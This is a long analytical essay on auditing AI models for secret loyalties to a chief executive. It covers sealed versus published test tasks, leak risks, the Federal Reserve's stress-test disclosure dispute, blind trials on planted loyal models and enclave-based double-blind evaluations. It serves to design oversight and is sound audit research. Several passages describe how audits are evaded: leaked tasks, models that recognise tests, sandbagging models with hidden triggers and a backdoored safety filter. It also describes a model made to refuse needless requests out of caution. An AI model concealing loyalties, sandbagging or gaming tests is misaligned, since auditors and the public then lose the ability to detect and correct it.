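An audit that catches a loyalty achieves little if half its readers reject the verdict. The critic and the company's friend have reason to accept a result when both have read the tasks and signed off on them, but everyone who reads the tasks could leak them. To limit that risk, the arbiter might have a few auditors write the 200 tasks and promise to show them to nobody, including the critic and the company's friend. Both sides would still agree on the question, the suspected principals and the 10-point threshold, but they would see only a hash of the tasks until the audit was over.

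### Losses while the tasks are sealed

Neither camp can check that the tasks are fair to its side without reading them. Suppose 160 of the 200 tasks are routine ones that mention the chief executive but have nothing at stake for her. Her model slants only the other 40, where it favours her 20 percentage points more often than it favours the other executives. Over all 200 tasks the gap is 20 × 40/200 = 4 points, so the model passes. The critic would have spotted the imbalance by reading the tasks. The company's friend might have spotted the opposite fault, such as documents that describe her more warmly than the other executives and so produce a gap in a clean model.

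The writers could make either mistake in good faith. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* (Isch, Tetlock and Clark, 2025) reports that one scholar who had worked with opponents saw an advantage in having to justify choices, because it exposed those that another team might find arbitrary. Auditors who write tasks in private don't have to justify their choices to anyone.

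The critic also cannot rule out that one of the writers has tipped off the company. Even a remark over lunch that the file contains a lot of translation might be enough. The other writers might not find out, just as many FrontierMath contributors did not know about OpenAI's access.

When the tasks are hidden, whichever side loses can call the verdict rigged. If the model fails with a gap of 12 points, the company's friend can say that the writers chose tasks to embarrass her. If it passes with a gap of 3, the critic can say that they avoided the tasks that mattered. The arbiter cannot answer either charge by showing the tasks. The signed record is also weaker, because the two camps agreed to the threshold but not to the tasks used to measure the gap.

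Regulators, journalists and customers cannot repeat the audit to see whether they get the same gap. In *A regulatory stress test to-do list*, Kupiec similarly complains that bank regulators prevent independent verification of their models by keeping the details confidential. Using data from the 2008 financial crisis, he argues that inaccurate models that outsiders cannot check could lead banks to misallocate resources.

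An innocent company may suffer most. It learns that its model failed by 12 points, but not whether the model favours the chief executive in briefings, in translations, or only in response to badly written documents. The company cannot fix the fault or show that there isn't one, and ministries may cancel their contracts with it.

### What disclosure afterwards restores

Suppose the arbiter publishes the tasks, the model's answers and the grades as soon as the audit ends. Some of the losses end, but others don't:

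| Loss | After disclosure |
|---|---|
| A camp cannot check that the tasks are fair. | This ends, although the camp can no longer improve the tasks before they count. |
| A camp cannot rule out a tip-off. | This remains, because the file looks the same whether or not somebody described it to the company. |
| The losing side can call the verdict rigged. | Anyone can now check complaints about the tasks, but not complaints about leaks. |
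| Outsiders cannot reproduce the result. | This ends only if they can also query the frozen model. |
| An innocent company cannot contest the result. | This ends if the agreement allows an appeal, though customers may already have left. |

Outsiders need the frozen model because the company can also read the published tasks and train the next version on them. A journalist who tries the tasks on the public service a month later may then find no gap and conclude that the auditors were wrong. If an auditor never discloses the tasks, as the Environmental Protection Agency never disclosed its driving tests, all five losses remain.

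The camps would have to write disclosure and appeals into their own contract with the company. The accord that six technology companies signed at the White House in September 2026 provides for external auditors, but it is voluntary and has no legal force, so it cannot make a company accept a criterion or an auditor publish one.

### When one auditor favours the developer

A leak hurts some auditors more than others. Suppose one of the task writers owes his career to the chief executive and describes the tasks to her. The company trains the model on similar tasks, and the model passes. The two of them know that the pass means nothing. The critic, the regulator and the ministries think the company had no chance to prepare, so they trust the result more than they would have trusted a pass on published tasks.

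If *k* auditors know the tasks and each leaks them with probability *q*, independently of the others, the secret survives with probability

(1 − *q*)ᵏ.

For example, suppose *q* is 10% and before the audit there is a 20% chance that the model is loyal. A clean model passes 95% of the time. A loyal model passes 10% of the time if the company has not prepared it, and always passes if the company has received a leak.

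| Auditors who know the tasks | Chance that the secret survives | Chance that a model that passes is loyal |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 81% | 7% |
| 5 | 59% | 11% |
| 10 | 35% | 15% |

The last figure would be about 3% if nobody could have leaked the tasks, and 21% if the company definitely had them. Because 21% is slightly higher than the auditors' estimate before they started, they would have learned nothing useful from the audit in that case. Everyone can allow for this when the tasks are published, but if secret tasks have leaked, the critic may put the risk at 3% when it is really 21%.

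The camps will not agree on *q*, the chance that an auditor leaks, either. The critic may think that each of the company's friends has a 30% chance of leaking and that her own colleagues never would. The assumption that auditors leak independently is also doubtful, because a company that can offer one auditor a job can offer jobs to several. Rival auditors are desirable because the company has influence over the people who test it, but that influence also makes it harder for the auditors to keep a shared secret.

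A tip-off to the company can only help the model pass, so suspecting one is no reason to doubt a failing verdict. But a hostile auditor could also exploit secrecy by anonymously posting some of the tasks the day before the audit and, if the model passed, citing the leak as a reason to ignore the result.

### The Federal Reserve's stress tests

Since 2009 the US central bank, the Federal Reserve, has tested large banks with a partly hidden criterion. It invents a severe recession and estimates how much each bank would lose. The Fed tells banks about the recession in advance and publishes each bank's result, but for years it withheld most details of its loss models, the equations it uses to estimate those losses. Since 2020 the results have helped determine how much capital each bank must hold, so a bad result can be expensive.

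In his speech *Stress Testing Banks* (2013), Ben Bernanke, then the Fed's chairman, gave one reason to keep the Fed's loss models secret. If banks could see the models, he argued, they would have less reason to maintain their own ways of measuring risk and might copy the Fed's to pass the stress test more easily. Every model has blind spots, so a "model monoculture" could leave all the banks open to the same failure. Bernanke also acknowledged that bankers called the models a "black box". Outside experts advised the Fed on whether the models were sound, but the banks could not check for themselves.

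The Fed also compared itself to a teacher who withholds the exam questions so that students cannot memorise the answers, according to Philstar's *Bernanke notes stress tests show stronger banks* (2013). The Fed explained in a Federal Register notice (2019) that if a bank knew the equations behind the stress test, it could rearrange its business to get a better result without reducing its risks. If the equations underestimated the danger of one kind of loan, many banks might buy those loans, and a shock to them would then hurt all those banks at once.

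One person who commented on the Fed's plans pointed to an earlier stress test that, according to a historical study, was ineffective because its model had been fully disclosed. The test belonged to the Office of Federal Housing Enterprise Oversight, which regulated the mortgage companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac. The case suggests that disclosure can weaken a test, but a test can fail for several reasons, and the government had to take over both companies in 2008, when many other financial firms were failing too.

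Some commenters asked the Fed to give more information to the banks alone. The Fed refused because it does not give banks information about the test that it withholds from the public. The two camps should likewise refuse if the company asks for a private look at the tasks.

Before the Fed's first stress test in 2009, many analysts and institutions warned that publishing estimated losses for individual banks would be destabilising. The Fed later concluded that publishing them had increased confidence in the process. This is evidence for publishing results, but it is weak evidence about publishing the equations, because knowing the equations would help a bank pass more than knowing last year's result would.

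By 2019 the Fed had moved towards a compromise. Duke University's *Model Secrecy and Stress Tests* (2020) reports that the Fed gave only a broad description of its models until 2018, then began to publish certain equations and key variables and to show how the models treated hypothetical loan portfolios. Banks could then see roughly how the test worked but could not calculate their own results exactly.

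### When to reveal the criterion

*Model Secrecy and Stress Tests* (Leitner and Williams, 2023) analyses when a regulator should reveal the model it uses to stress-test banks. In its theory, revealing the model lets banks game the test, but hiding it can make them avoid socially beneficial investments for fear of failing.

An example with invented numbers shows both effects. A bank is considering some loans that will earn it 4 if it passes the test and cost it 10 if they make it fail. It cannot see the Fed's model and thinks it has a 40% chance of failing. On average it would gain

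0.6 × 4 − 0.4 × 10 = −1.6,

so it doesn't make the loans, even if they would have helped the economy and were safe enough. If the Fed reveals its model, the bank makes the loans whenever it knows they will pass, including when the model has underestimated their risk.

The Fed could instead keep the model secret and make the test easier. If that cuts the chance of failure to 20%, the bank's average gain is 0.8 × 4 − 0.2 × 10 = 1.2, and it makes the loans. But an easier test also lets more weak banks pass. Leitner and Williams show that a regulator can always stop banks from being too cautious this way, but that some disclosure may still be better, such as when banks have a strong appetite for risk or when a shortage of capital would not do much harm. In the second case, gaming the test does less damage because little depends on the bank having enough capital.

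An honest AI company could become too cautious in a similar way. If it doesn't know what the auditors will count as favouritism, it might train its model to refuse any request that mentions the chief executive, or to add a criticism of her to every summary. Civil servants would then get worse work from the model, even though it had never been loyal to anyone. The camps could reassure the company by raising the threshold from 10 points to 15, but a model with a real gap of 12 would then pass.

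Missing slight, accidental favouritism does limited harm, but missing a loyalty that the chief executive installed to keep herself in power could do great harm, which also strengthens the argument for secrecy. The economic theory covers only part of the auditors' problem, because it does not include an auditor who reveals the test to one bank and hides it from everyone else.

### The banks' lawsuit and the move to disclosure

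In December 2024 the Fed announced that it would propose changes to make the stress test more transparent. Industry groups sued it the same month. According to 鲍's *美联储6比1投票通过压力测试改革*, the groups represented banks such as JPMorgan Chase and Goldman Sachs, and wanted more transparency and a say in making the rules. They complained partly that the opaque models gave volatile results (Hintze, 2026).

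The banks had support inside the Fed. In a statement, Michelle Bowman, its vice chair for supervision, criticised the stress-testing programme for "the absence of any meaningful appeals process" (Volkova, *Fed proposal would publish full stress test models*). She also regretted that the Fed had acted "only after a lawsuit became inevitable" (*Fed Proposes Greater Transparency in Stress Testing Framework*). An honest company facing a sealed loyalty audit could make the same complaint about appeals.

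Under the new approach set out in *Enhanced Transparency and Public Accountability of the Supervisory Stress Test Models* (2025), the Federal Reserve published the equations, variables and coefficients of its loss models where these applied, along with the models' known limitations, its reasons for choosing them and the alternatives it had considered. It proposed to do this every year and to invite comments on the scenarios and on any important change to the models. It would have to answer substantial comments on a model change before using it. The Fed expected this to increase confidence that the tests were fair, bring in corrections from academics and analysts, and help banks plan their capital better.

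In early 2026 the Fed also decided to leave banks' stress buffers, the part of their capital requirements that depends on the test, unchanged through 2027. By then it might be able to calculate new ones from models that took account of public comments (*FRB Finalizes 2026 Bank Stress Tests*). The camps could adopt a similar rule for new kinds of task. They would try them out in one audit, but the results wouldn't affect the verdict until both sides had criticised the tasks.

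The Fed's board approved the final rules on 30 September 2026 by six votes to one (Campbell, 2026, *Fed finalizes stress test reforms, takes comment on scenarios*). From 2028 the Fed will average each bank's results over two years if the bank took part in both. It expects the changes to roughly halve the yearly swings in capital requirements without changing the total much. On 3 December the banking groups told a federal court in Ohio that they were dropping their lawsuit (Hill, 2026, *Bank Groups Drop Fed Stress-Testing Suit After Overhaul*).

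The groups still had complaints, but more specific ones. According to 中财网's *美联储压力测试透明度提升 银行资本规划空间扩大* (2026), they suggested improving how the Fed estimates income from sources other than interest, such as credit card rewards programmes and wealth management. Before the Fed published its equations, banks could object to the result or to the secrecy, but could not easily say which part of the calculation was wrong.

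The dissenting governor, Michael Barr, thought the changes would significantly weaken the test. TNOnline's *BC dos EUA encerra alterações para elevar transparência e responsabilidade* reports that he feared the Fed would come to rely on a test that lacked credibility and could no longer show whether the largest banks had enough capital. Christopher Appel, a former Fed official now at the think tank Better Markets, argued that the Fed should stop using an increasingly hollow exercise to set capital requirements. He would use the tests more flexibly, to find weaknesses and challenge the banks' assumptions.

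Disclosure therefore satisfied the banks but gave people who wanted stricter supervision more reason to doubt the test. The same could happen with the chief executive's model. If the camps published all 200 tasks, the company could no longer complain that it had been judged in secret, but the critic would object that it had seen the test in advance.

Besides seeing the equations, the banks won a say in future changes and steadier capital requirements, so disclosure alone may not explain why they dropped the lawsuit. It is too early to know whether they will game the published models. Even if they do, the Fed has an advantage over the two camps, because it collects detailed data on the banks' loans and can see when a bank shifts towards loans that get favourable results under its models. Auditors have no similar way to see that a company has moved a loyalty from summaries to translations.

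### Whether open criteria win acceptance

Adversarial collaborations are more open than sealed audits, since both sides help design the test and can see everything in it. Even so, hardly any participants concede defeat. Isch and colleagues questioned 29 scholars from 13 such projects, most of them former adversaries and three of them arbiters. About 34% reported that somebody's beliefs had shifted, and 24% that nobody's had. The other 41% gave more complicated answers, such as that each theory had evolved a little.

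No scholar in the survey thought the results fitted their opponent's view better than their own. Five complained that their opponents had not changed their minds enough. Isch and colleagues knew of no adversarial collaboration in which one side had openly admitted a thorough defeat. Stubbornness could explain this, but many of the results may have been mixed. One arbiter who had overseen several projects said that nobody had entirely changed their mind, and that the results so far had not required it. Scholars whose theories did well may also have been more willing to answer the survey.

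These figures are probably too favourable, because the survey missed scholars who could not agree on a test or who walked away from the results. The team contacted 87 people, and everyone who replied had finished a project or was close to finishing one. The team found one project that had collapsed, after which the two sides published separate papers, but nobody from an abandoned project took part.

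Still, most participants reported no conflict, and none rated the work as worse than their other research. Twenty-seven of the 29 would do it again, though nine of those would need the right opponent or question. One was glad that everyone had to agree beforehand on what a good project looked like, instead of arguing afterwards about data that only one side had collected.

This kind of acceptance may be enough for an audit. The critic can still believe that the chief executive's model is loyal while confirming that the 200 tasks were reasonable and that the model passed them, and a regulator could act on that confirmation. If the writers had kept the tasks from her, she could not vouch for them, so a sealed audit loses the one form of agreement that open collaborations reliably produce.

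An agreement between participants does not bind anyone else, as a dispute about consciousness shows. Kahneman had doubted that rival theorists in a programme of adversarial collaborations would accept unwelcome results. In one of these collaborations, the Cogitate consortium tested two theories. According to global neuronal workspace theory, we become conscious of something when the brain broadcasts it widely, with areas at the front playing a large role. Integrated information theory ties consciousness to how closely the parts of a system are integrated, and its supporters expect the relevant activity mainly at the back of the brain. Supporters of both theories agreed on predictions in advance, and independent laboratories recorded the brain activity of 256 people as they looked at images.

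The results, which the consortium presented in 2023 and published in *Nature* in 2025, challenged both theories, but neither camp abandoned its own. The researchers did not find the sustained synchronisation at the back of the brain that integrated information theory predicted, and they generally did not find the burst of activity that the workspace theory predicted when an image disappeared.

A larger dispute began outside the project in September 2023, when 124 researchers signed an open letter that called integrated information theory pseudoscience and objected to news coverage presenting it as a leading theory. They argued that the experiments had tested some predictions that particular theorists had made but that did not really follow from the theory's core ideas. On this view, even a complete success would have given the theory little support.

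Outsiders might raise an objection like the letter's against the chief executive's audit, arguing that tasks about summaries and briefings don't test the loyalty people are worried about. They could do so even if both camps had signed the criterion. The consortium's predictions were public, so other scientists could read them and judge whether the letter's objection was fair. But if the 200 tasks stayed sealed, outsiders could suspect that they tested the wrong thing, and nobody could show them otherwise.

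## How rival auditors can check a test they cannot all see

People trust a pregnancy test without understanding its chemistry because somebody has tried it on many women whom doctors already knew to be pregnant or not. The critic and the company's friend could trust sealed tasks in the same way, without reading them, if they knew how often the tasks correctly flag a loyal model and how often they wrongly flag a clean one.

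### Blind trials on planted models

The arbiter would hire a builder with no ties to either camp. The builder prepares some models that are secretly loyal to the chief executive, some that are loyal to the head of a rival firm whom the critic once advised, and some clean ones, and gives them code names. The builder never sees the tasks, and the people who wrote the tasks don't know which model is which. The task writers run the tasks on every model on their own machines, then say which models they would fail and whom they think each of those favours. The arbiter then publishes the results for each group.

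A trial like this could expose faults that a camp would otherwise find only by reading the tasks. If the chief executive had nothing at stake in most of the tasks, they would catch few of the models loyal to her. If the documents described her too warmly, clean models would fail. And if the tasks caught 60% of the models loyal to the rival but only 20% of those loyal to her, the critic could object to the tasks without reading any of them.

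Auditors can do badly in such a trial. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) tested whether auditors could spot sandbagging, where a model hides its capabilities. One team trained five models, two of which underperformed on some tests unless the prompt contained a hidden trigger. The other three were clean, but the team gave two of them odd habits, such as overusing double negatives, to attract suspicion. A second team had 160 person-hours to find the sandbaggers. To win, it had to assign a probability of sandbagging of at least 90% to each sandbagger and at most 50% to each clean model. A referee judged its evidence.

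The auditors classified one of the five models correctly. They accused all three clean models and named a sandbagger as the only model fit for release. When they could also train the models, they classified two correctly. The earlier game that Anthropic organised could not have revealed this tendency to make false accusations, because all four teams examined the same model, which did have a hidden objective.

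Taylor and colleagues used ten models, including five in a practice game, and say that this is too few to estimate detection rates. The number that the camps need depends on how precise they want to be:

| Models in the group | Margin of error if the tasks catch 60% of loyal models | Highest plausible false alarm rate if no clean model fails |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | ±30 points | 26% |
| 60 | ±12 points | 5% |
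| 100 | ±10 points | 3% |
| 300 | ±6 points | 1% |

Both columns use 95% confidence. About 100 models in each group is a reasonable minimum. If the true detection rate were 60% for models loyal to one side's figures and 40% for models loyal to the other's, the camps would need nearly 100 loyal models on each side for an 80% chance of noticing the difference. With 100 clean models as well, the builder has to supply 300, which is feasible because it can adapt copies of open models instead of training new ones.

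If the builder makes a hundred models all the same way, they provide much less evidence than a hundred models made in different ways. The agent in AuditBench did more than twice as well against one kind of training as against another, so the builder should use many kinds. A builder who wanted to save money might also plant simple backdoors instead of loyalties. Lamerton and Roger found that a model learned to answer a fixed phrase with a fixed reply after fewer than 900 examples, while their narrow loyalty needed a file of about 60,000 conversations to show up 70% of the time. The camps would learn little about the loyalty they are worried about from a trial full of fixed-phrase backdoors.

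A clean model, with nothing planted in it, may still have faults. Sheshadri and colleagues did not remove the quirks already in their original model, so an auditor could report a real fault that nobody had planted. Likewise, a supposedly clean model might slightly favour the chief executive by accident, and the arbiter would then count a correct finding as a false alarm.

Planted loyalties are probably easier to find than real ones. The builder has to confirm that each loyalty works before using the model, so a loyalty too subtle for the builder to measure never enters the trial. The builder also has less time and money than the chief executive, and less reason to hide the loyalty well, because being caught wouldn't end the builder's career. If the auditors detect 60% of planted loyalties, the camps should therefore treat that as the most they could expect for real ones. The camps also have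 to trust the builder, who could make a weak set of tasks look strong by planting crude loyalties. Each camp could guard against this by supplying some of the planted models itself.

### Separate private tests

The camps can't learn from a blind trial in March whether somebody described the tasks to the company in April. They can limit the damage from a leak by writing separate sets of tasks. For example, the critic's camp, the camp of the company's friend and a team from the regulator could each write 200 tasks and show them to nobody else.

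A public rule would define which tasks are admissible. It might require every task to use invented documents, leave a blank for the executive's name and firm, and belong to one of ten listed kinds. It might also require that the executive have something at stake in at least half of each set. The camps would then put each set through the blind trial and discard any that failed more than 5% of the clean models or caught fewer than half of the loyal ones. This would stop the critic from writing tasks that no model could pass, and the company's friend from writing tasks that every model would pass.

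Suppose four people in each of the three camps know its tasks, and each has a 10% chance of leaking them. If all twelve shared one test, it would have a 28% chance of staying secret. With three separate sets, there is a 96% chance that at least one stays secret. The critic also regains some of what she lost when the tasks were sealed, because she has read a third of the test and knows her own colleagues better than the others. If the model passes the tasks she wrote, she has little reason to object that they avoided what mattered.

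She still can't read the other 400 tasks, and nobody outside her camp checks her own tasks for mistakes. If one set leaks, it may also help the company with the others, since training on some tasks can carry over to similar ones. A public rule that defines admissible tasks more closely will make the three sets more alike, so the company will gain more from seeing one of them.

The camps need rules for running the private sets too. *GUIGuard-Bench* (2026), a privacy test for AI agents that operate a computer screen, publishes such rules for its own private set. The record of every run must include the exact version of the data, the prompts and the model that scores the answers, along with the number of retries. Recording retries matters because a camp could otherwise repeat a run in secret until it liked the result. The test does not go ahead unless the provider of the tested model can promise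 not to keep the prompts.

A technical safeguard would be better than a promise. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) describes one that Google and several partners tried in August 2026. It uses a secure enclave, a computer whose chip encrypts everything in memory so that even the machine's owner cannot read it. The chip holds a secret key from its manufacturer and uses it to sign a hash of the software it is running. The developer and the evaluator each check this hash and approve the code. The developer then uploads the model's weights, the evaluator uploads the prompts, and the enclave runs the test, releases the result and shuts down.

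Two evaluators used the enclave, each with its own unpublished prompts. AVERI, a non-profit that audits AI systems, had reserve prompts from AILuminate that no model had ever processed, and Singapore's AI Safety Institute had prompts written for Singapore. Both tested Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a small Google model, for harmful content, not loyalty. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) reports that the evaluators could not see the weights and Google could not see the prompts. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* acknowledges that an earlier trial, in 2024, protected only public material.

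The pilot would not yet satisfy auditors who suspect the developer. An enclave protects its users as long as the cloud company and the chip's manufacturer do not collude, but here the cloud company was also the developer. Google's services signed and verified the report on which software was running, and the evaluators could not inspect all of Google's code. AVERI knew this and accepted the arrangement. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) adds that AVERI alone graded its run, and that Google received a confidential report while the public got no safety score. The camps would want a cloud outside the chief executive's control and a contract requiring them to publish the verdict.

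The extra computation is a smaller obstacle. Trask and colleagues put it at under 5%, and found that legal agreements and code review took more effort than the hardware. They have not yet tried the method on the largest models, which would need many linked processors.

### Combining three verdicts

Three sets produce three verdicts, and the camps have to agree in advance how to combine them. Suppose each set fails a loyal model 60% of the time and a clean one 5% of the time, which is realistic for 100 tasks and a 10-point threshold. If a clean model's answers were favourable at random half the time, its gap would exceed 10 points in about 4% of audits. A model with a true gap of 12 points would exceed the threshold in about 64%.

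If the three sets err independently, the chance that at least one fails a loyal model is 1 − 0.4³, or 93.6%. The chance that at least two do is 3 × 0.6² × 0.4 + 0.6³, or 64.8%, and the chance that all three do is 0.6³, or 21.6%. The same formulas give the false alarm rates. The last two columns below show what happens when one camp cheats, either by writing or leaking its set so that every model passes (first column) or by rigging it so that every model fails (second column). Each pair of figures gives the rate for loyal models, then the rate for clean ones.

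| The model fails if | Three honest sets | One set always passes it | One set always fails it |
|---|---|---|---|
| any set fails it | 93.6% / 14.3% | 84% / 9.8% | 100% / 100% |
| two or more fail it | 64.8% / 0.7% | 36% / 0.25% | 84% / 9.8% |
| all three fail it | 21.6% / 0.01% | 0% / 0% | 36% / 0.25% |

The critic gains most from the first rule, because her set of tasks can fail the model on its own. If failing the model requires unanimity, the company's friend can save a loyal model by leaking his own tasks, so that rule helps the company most. Under a majority rule, neither of them can decide the result alone, though one corrupt camp can still reduce detection from 65% to 36% or raise false alarms from under 1% to nearly 10%.

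The rule also changes what a verdict means. Suppose the model had a 20% chance of being loyal before the audit. Failing under the "any set" rule raises that chance to 62%, so more than a third of the models that fail this way are clean. Failing under a majority rule raises it to 96%. But a model that passes under the majority rule still has an 8% chance of being loyal, compared with 2% under the "any set" rule.

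The camps can get some of the benefits of both rules by adding a second round. If the model fails two sets of tasks, it fails the audit. If it fails only one, each camp runs fresh tasks, and the model fails the audit if it fails two of the new sets. With independent errors, this catches 83% of loyal models and wrongly fails 0.8% of clean ones, which is far better than a single majority vote. Only about one clean model in seven needs the second round.

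The sets will not err independently, however. Some loyalties are harder to find than others, and a model that recognises one camp's tasks as a test will probably recognise the other camps' tasks too. Suppose each set catches 90% of the half of loyal models that are easy to detect, and 30% of the half that are hard. Each set still catches 60% on average, but the "any set" rule now catches 83% instead of 94%, and a majority rule catches 59% instead of 65%. Only the unanimity rule catches more, 38% instead of 22%, because the sets agree more often.

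Some clean models can also share a quirk that makes them more likely to fail every camp's set. If one in ten clean models fails each set 32% of the time and the others fail each set 2% of the time, the average false alarm rate is still 5%. But a majority rule would then wrongly fail 2.5% of clean models, more than three times as many as before. In the extreme case, where the three sets always give the same verdict, all three rules have a 60% detection rate and a 5% false alarm rate, so the second and third sets add nothing.

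Results for real models suggest that this is a serious problem. All five of Lamerton and Roger's fixed techniques found nothing when the auditors didn't know the principal, so combining them under any rule would still have found nothing. Different methods can complement each other, though. In AuditBench, an agent using ordinary chat identified a habit of deferring to mistaken users in 17 of 64 investigations. When it could also read transcripts from Petri, it succeeded in 41. Petri made the agent less successful at finding a hidden concern about animal welfare, which it identified 60 times with chat alone and 37 times with Petri. The camps would therefore learn more from three methods than from three sets of similar summaries. In the blind trial, they could measure the overlap by counting how often the sets miss the same planted model.

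### Symmetry checks that anyone can run

The camps' method has compared the chief executive with other people from the start, and this kind of symmetry check can be public. *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* recommends testing a prioritised list of principals with matched controls. A journalist who has read the method can write a complaint about the chief executive, change the name and firm, ask the model to summarise both versions, and compare the summaries. She can do this without access to the sealed tasks, using a complaint the company has never seen.

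*A Framework for Detecting Secret Loyalties in AI* describes an informal audit attempted at a hackathon in July 2026. The organisers supplied small models with a loyalty to an unnamed principal. One model denied having any hidden loyalty when its auditor asked. But when the auditor gave it identical business scenarios with different company names, it recommended regulatory scrutiny for one company and made excuses for the other's market power. The auditor had only one model and no clean version to compare it with, so the double standard might have already been in the original model.

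The people used for comparison should come from different camps. Lamerton and Roger trained one model on examples of its loyalty but gave it none in which it refused to help other politicians. It also acted loyally towards other politicians in up to 19 of 100 conversations, mostly for those with the same kind of politics as its principal. Their AI judge tended to over-count, and they think the true figure may be nearer 13. If the critic had compared this model's principal with three of his allies, the gap in how the model treated them would have looked smaller than its gap with politicians in general. The chief executive's comparison group should likewise include people she has quarrelled with.

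Suppose a company's model gives favourable answers about the chief executive 70% of the time and about other executives 50% of the time. If the camps name the four comparison executives in advance, the company can train the model to answer as favourably about those four as about her. The measured gap disappears, but she keeps nearly all of her advantage over other executives.

The camps can prevent this by publishing a list of 50 figures and drawing four of them at random after the company freezes the model. A company that had prepared for four of the 50 would reduce the average gap only from 20 points to about 18. To hide the gap reliably, it would have to make the model kind to most of the figures on the list. The camps could detect that by comparing how much the model praises the figures with how much other companies' models do.

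The method is therefore fairly safe to publish. If the company responds by making the model treat everyone on the list fairly in every kind of task, it has removed the favouritism. But it could instead train the model to detect swaps. A report that a famously popular executive faces a revolt by his directors looks invented, and the model could learn to treat people fairly whenever a story conflicts with its training data. Some of her interests also have no counterpart. If she is the only executive facing a criminal inquiry, the camps have no real case to compare with the model's treatment of hers.

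Auditors with white-box access can make the same comparison inside the model by checking whether its internal activity gives one person a special role in its decisions. *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* warns that such a role may be hard to distinguish from ordinary knowledge, since a model contains more information about some executives than others. A loyalty with a narrow trigger may also leave fewer traces.

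### One complete audit

The four repairs work best together, along with the sealed criteria, random draws and escrow. The procedure below combines these parts, and nobody appears to have proposed or tried the whole of it. The Google pilot comes closest, since two evaluators ran separate private tests on a model whose weights they could not see, but it had no planted models, rival camps or rule for combining verdicts. Taylor and colleagues' game had planted models, clean decoys and a referee, but no outside developer who might learn the test.

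| Step | Public | Sealed | Drawn at random | How somebody could still win |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. The camps sign the rules. | The question, suspects, methods, 10-point threshold, rule for admissible tasks, list of 50 figures, and majority rule with a second round | Nothing | Nothing | The company confines the loyalty to a kind of task that the rules leave out. |
| 2. Each of the three camps writes 200 tasks. | A hash of each set, in the register | The tasks | Nothing | An auditor describes his set to the company. |
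| 3. The builder runs the blind trial. | Each set's detection and false alarm rates | Which models are planted, until the audit ends | The models' code names | The builder plants crude loyalties, so a weak set looks strong. |
| 4. The company freezes the model and its settings. | Their hash | The weights | Nothing | The company has already trained the model on a leaked set, or to recognise tests. |
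| 5. The camps and the company generate a random number. | The number and everyone's share of it | Nothing, once they have revealed their shares | Four comparison figures, and 100 tasks from each set | The company refuses to reveal its share, unless the arbiter holds a copy. |
| 6. The camps run the tasks in an enclave. | The software's hash and the number of retries | The tasks, answers and weights | Nothing | The company hides something in code that nobody can inspect. |
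| 7. Graders mark the answers, and the arbiter combines the verdicts. | Each set's gap and verdict | The unused tasks | The order in which graders see the answers | The graders are biased, or two camps collude. |
| 8. The arbiter discloses the used tasks, hears objections and puts a copy of the model in escrow. | The used tasks, the answers and the grades | The unused tasks and the escrow copy | The dates of checks on the model customers use | The company changes the model between checks. |

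Suppose the gap in the chief executive's favour is 14 points on the critic's set, 8 on the regulator's and 3 on the friend's. The model has failed only one set, so the arbiter runs the other 100 tasks from each. The company can't prepare for this second round because the model is frozen. The gaps are now 13, 12 and 2. The model has failed two sets, so it fails overall.

The critic may say that the company's friend leaked his tasks. She could be right, but an unleaked set that misses 40% of loyal models would miss twice in a row about 16% of the time if the rounds were independent. The majority rule lets the camps reach a verdict without deciding whether he leaked them. The company can then read the 600 used tasks and argue that some were unfair, and the arbiter can recalculate the gaps without those tasks. If the company repairs the model and asks for another audit, the camps need new tasks.

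The camps need to choose graders as carefully as they choose task writers. An AI grader from the same company as the tested model may share its loyalty and mark slanted answers as neutral. *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* recommends that governments get their evaluation tools from sources independent of the systems they evaluate. It also cites an experiment by Bowers and colleagues in which 32 poisoned examples were enough to put a backdoor in a safety filter. The camps could use models from two other companies as graders and have people check every answer on which the two disagree, plus a random sample of the rest.

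The procedure tolerates leaks fairly well. In one example, four people in each camp know its tasks, each person has a 10% chance of leaking them, and the model always passes a leaked set. If each set, when kept secret, detects a loyalty 60% of the time and the errors are independent, the two rounds together detect it about 47% of the time. A single test of the same strength that all twelve people knew would detect it about 17% of the time.

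The danger for an honest company is that the critic and the regulator both want its model to fail, since together they can outvote the auditor friendly to the company. The blind trial makes it harder for them to write unfair tasks, but they could write fair ones and have sympathetic graders mark the answers harshly. Hiding the executive's name from graders gives some protection, and so does disclosing every answer, because outsiders can then grade them again.

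The chief executive's best chance of getting a secretly loyal model past the audit is to use one that can detect that all three sets are tests, or one that acts on its loyalty only in circumstances that none of the tasks contains. Either model would answer as a clean model does and pass about 99% of the time, even if nobody leaked a task. The blind trial would reveal this problem only if the builder had planted loyalties concealed in the same way. The camps should therefore ask the builder to include some models that behave well whenever an input looks like a test, and publish the detection rate for those models separately.
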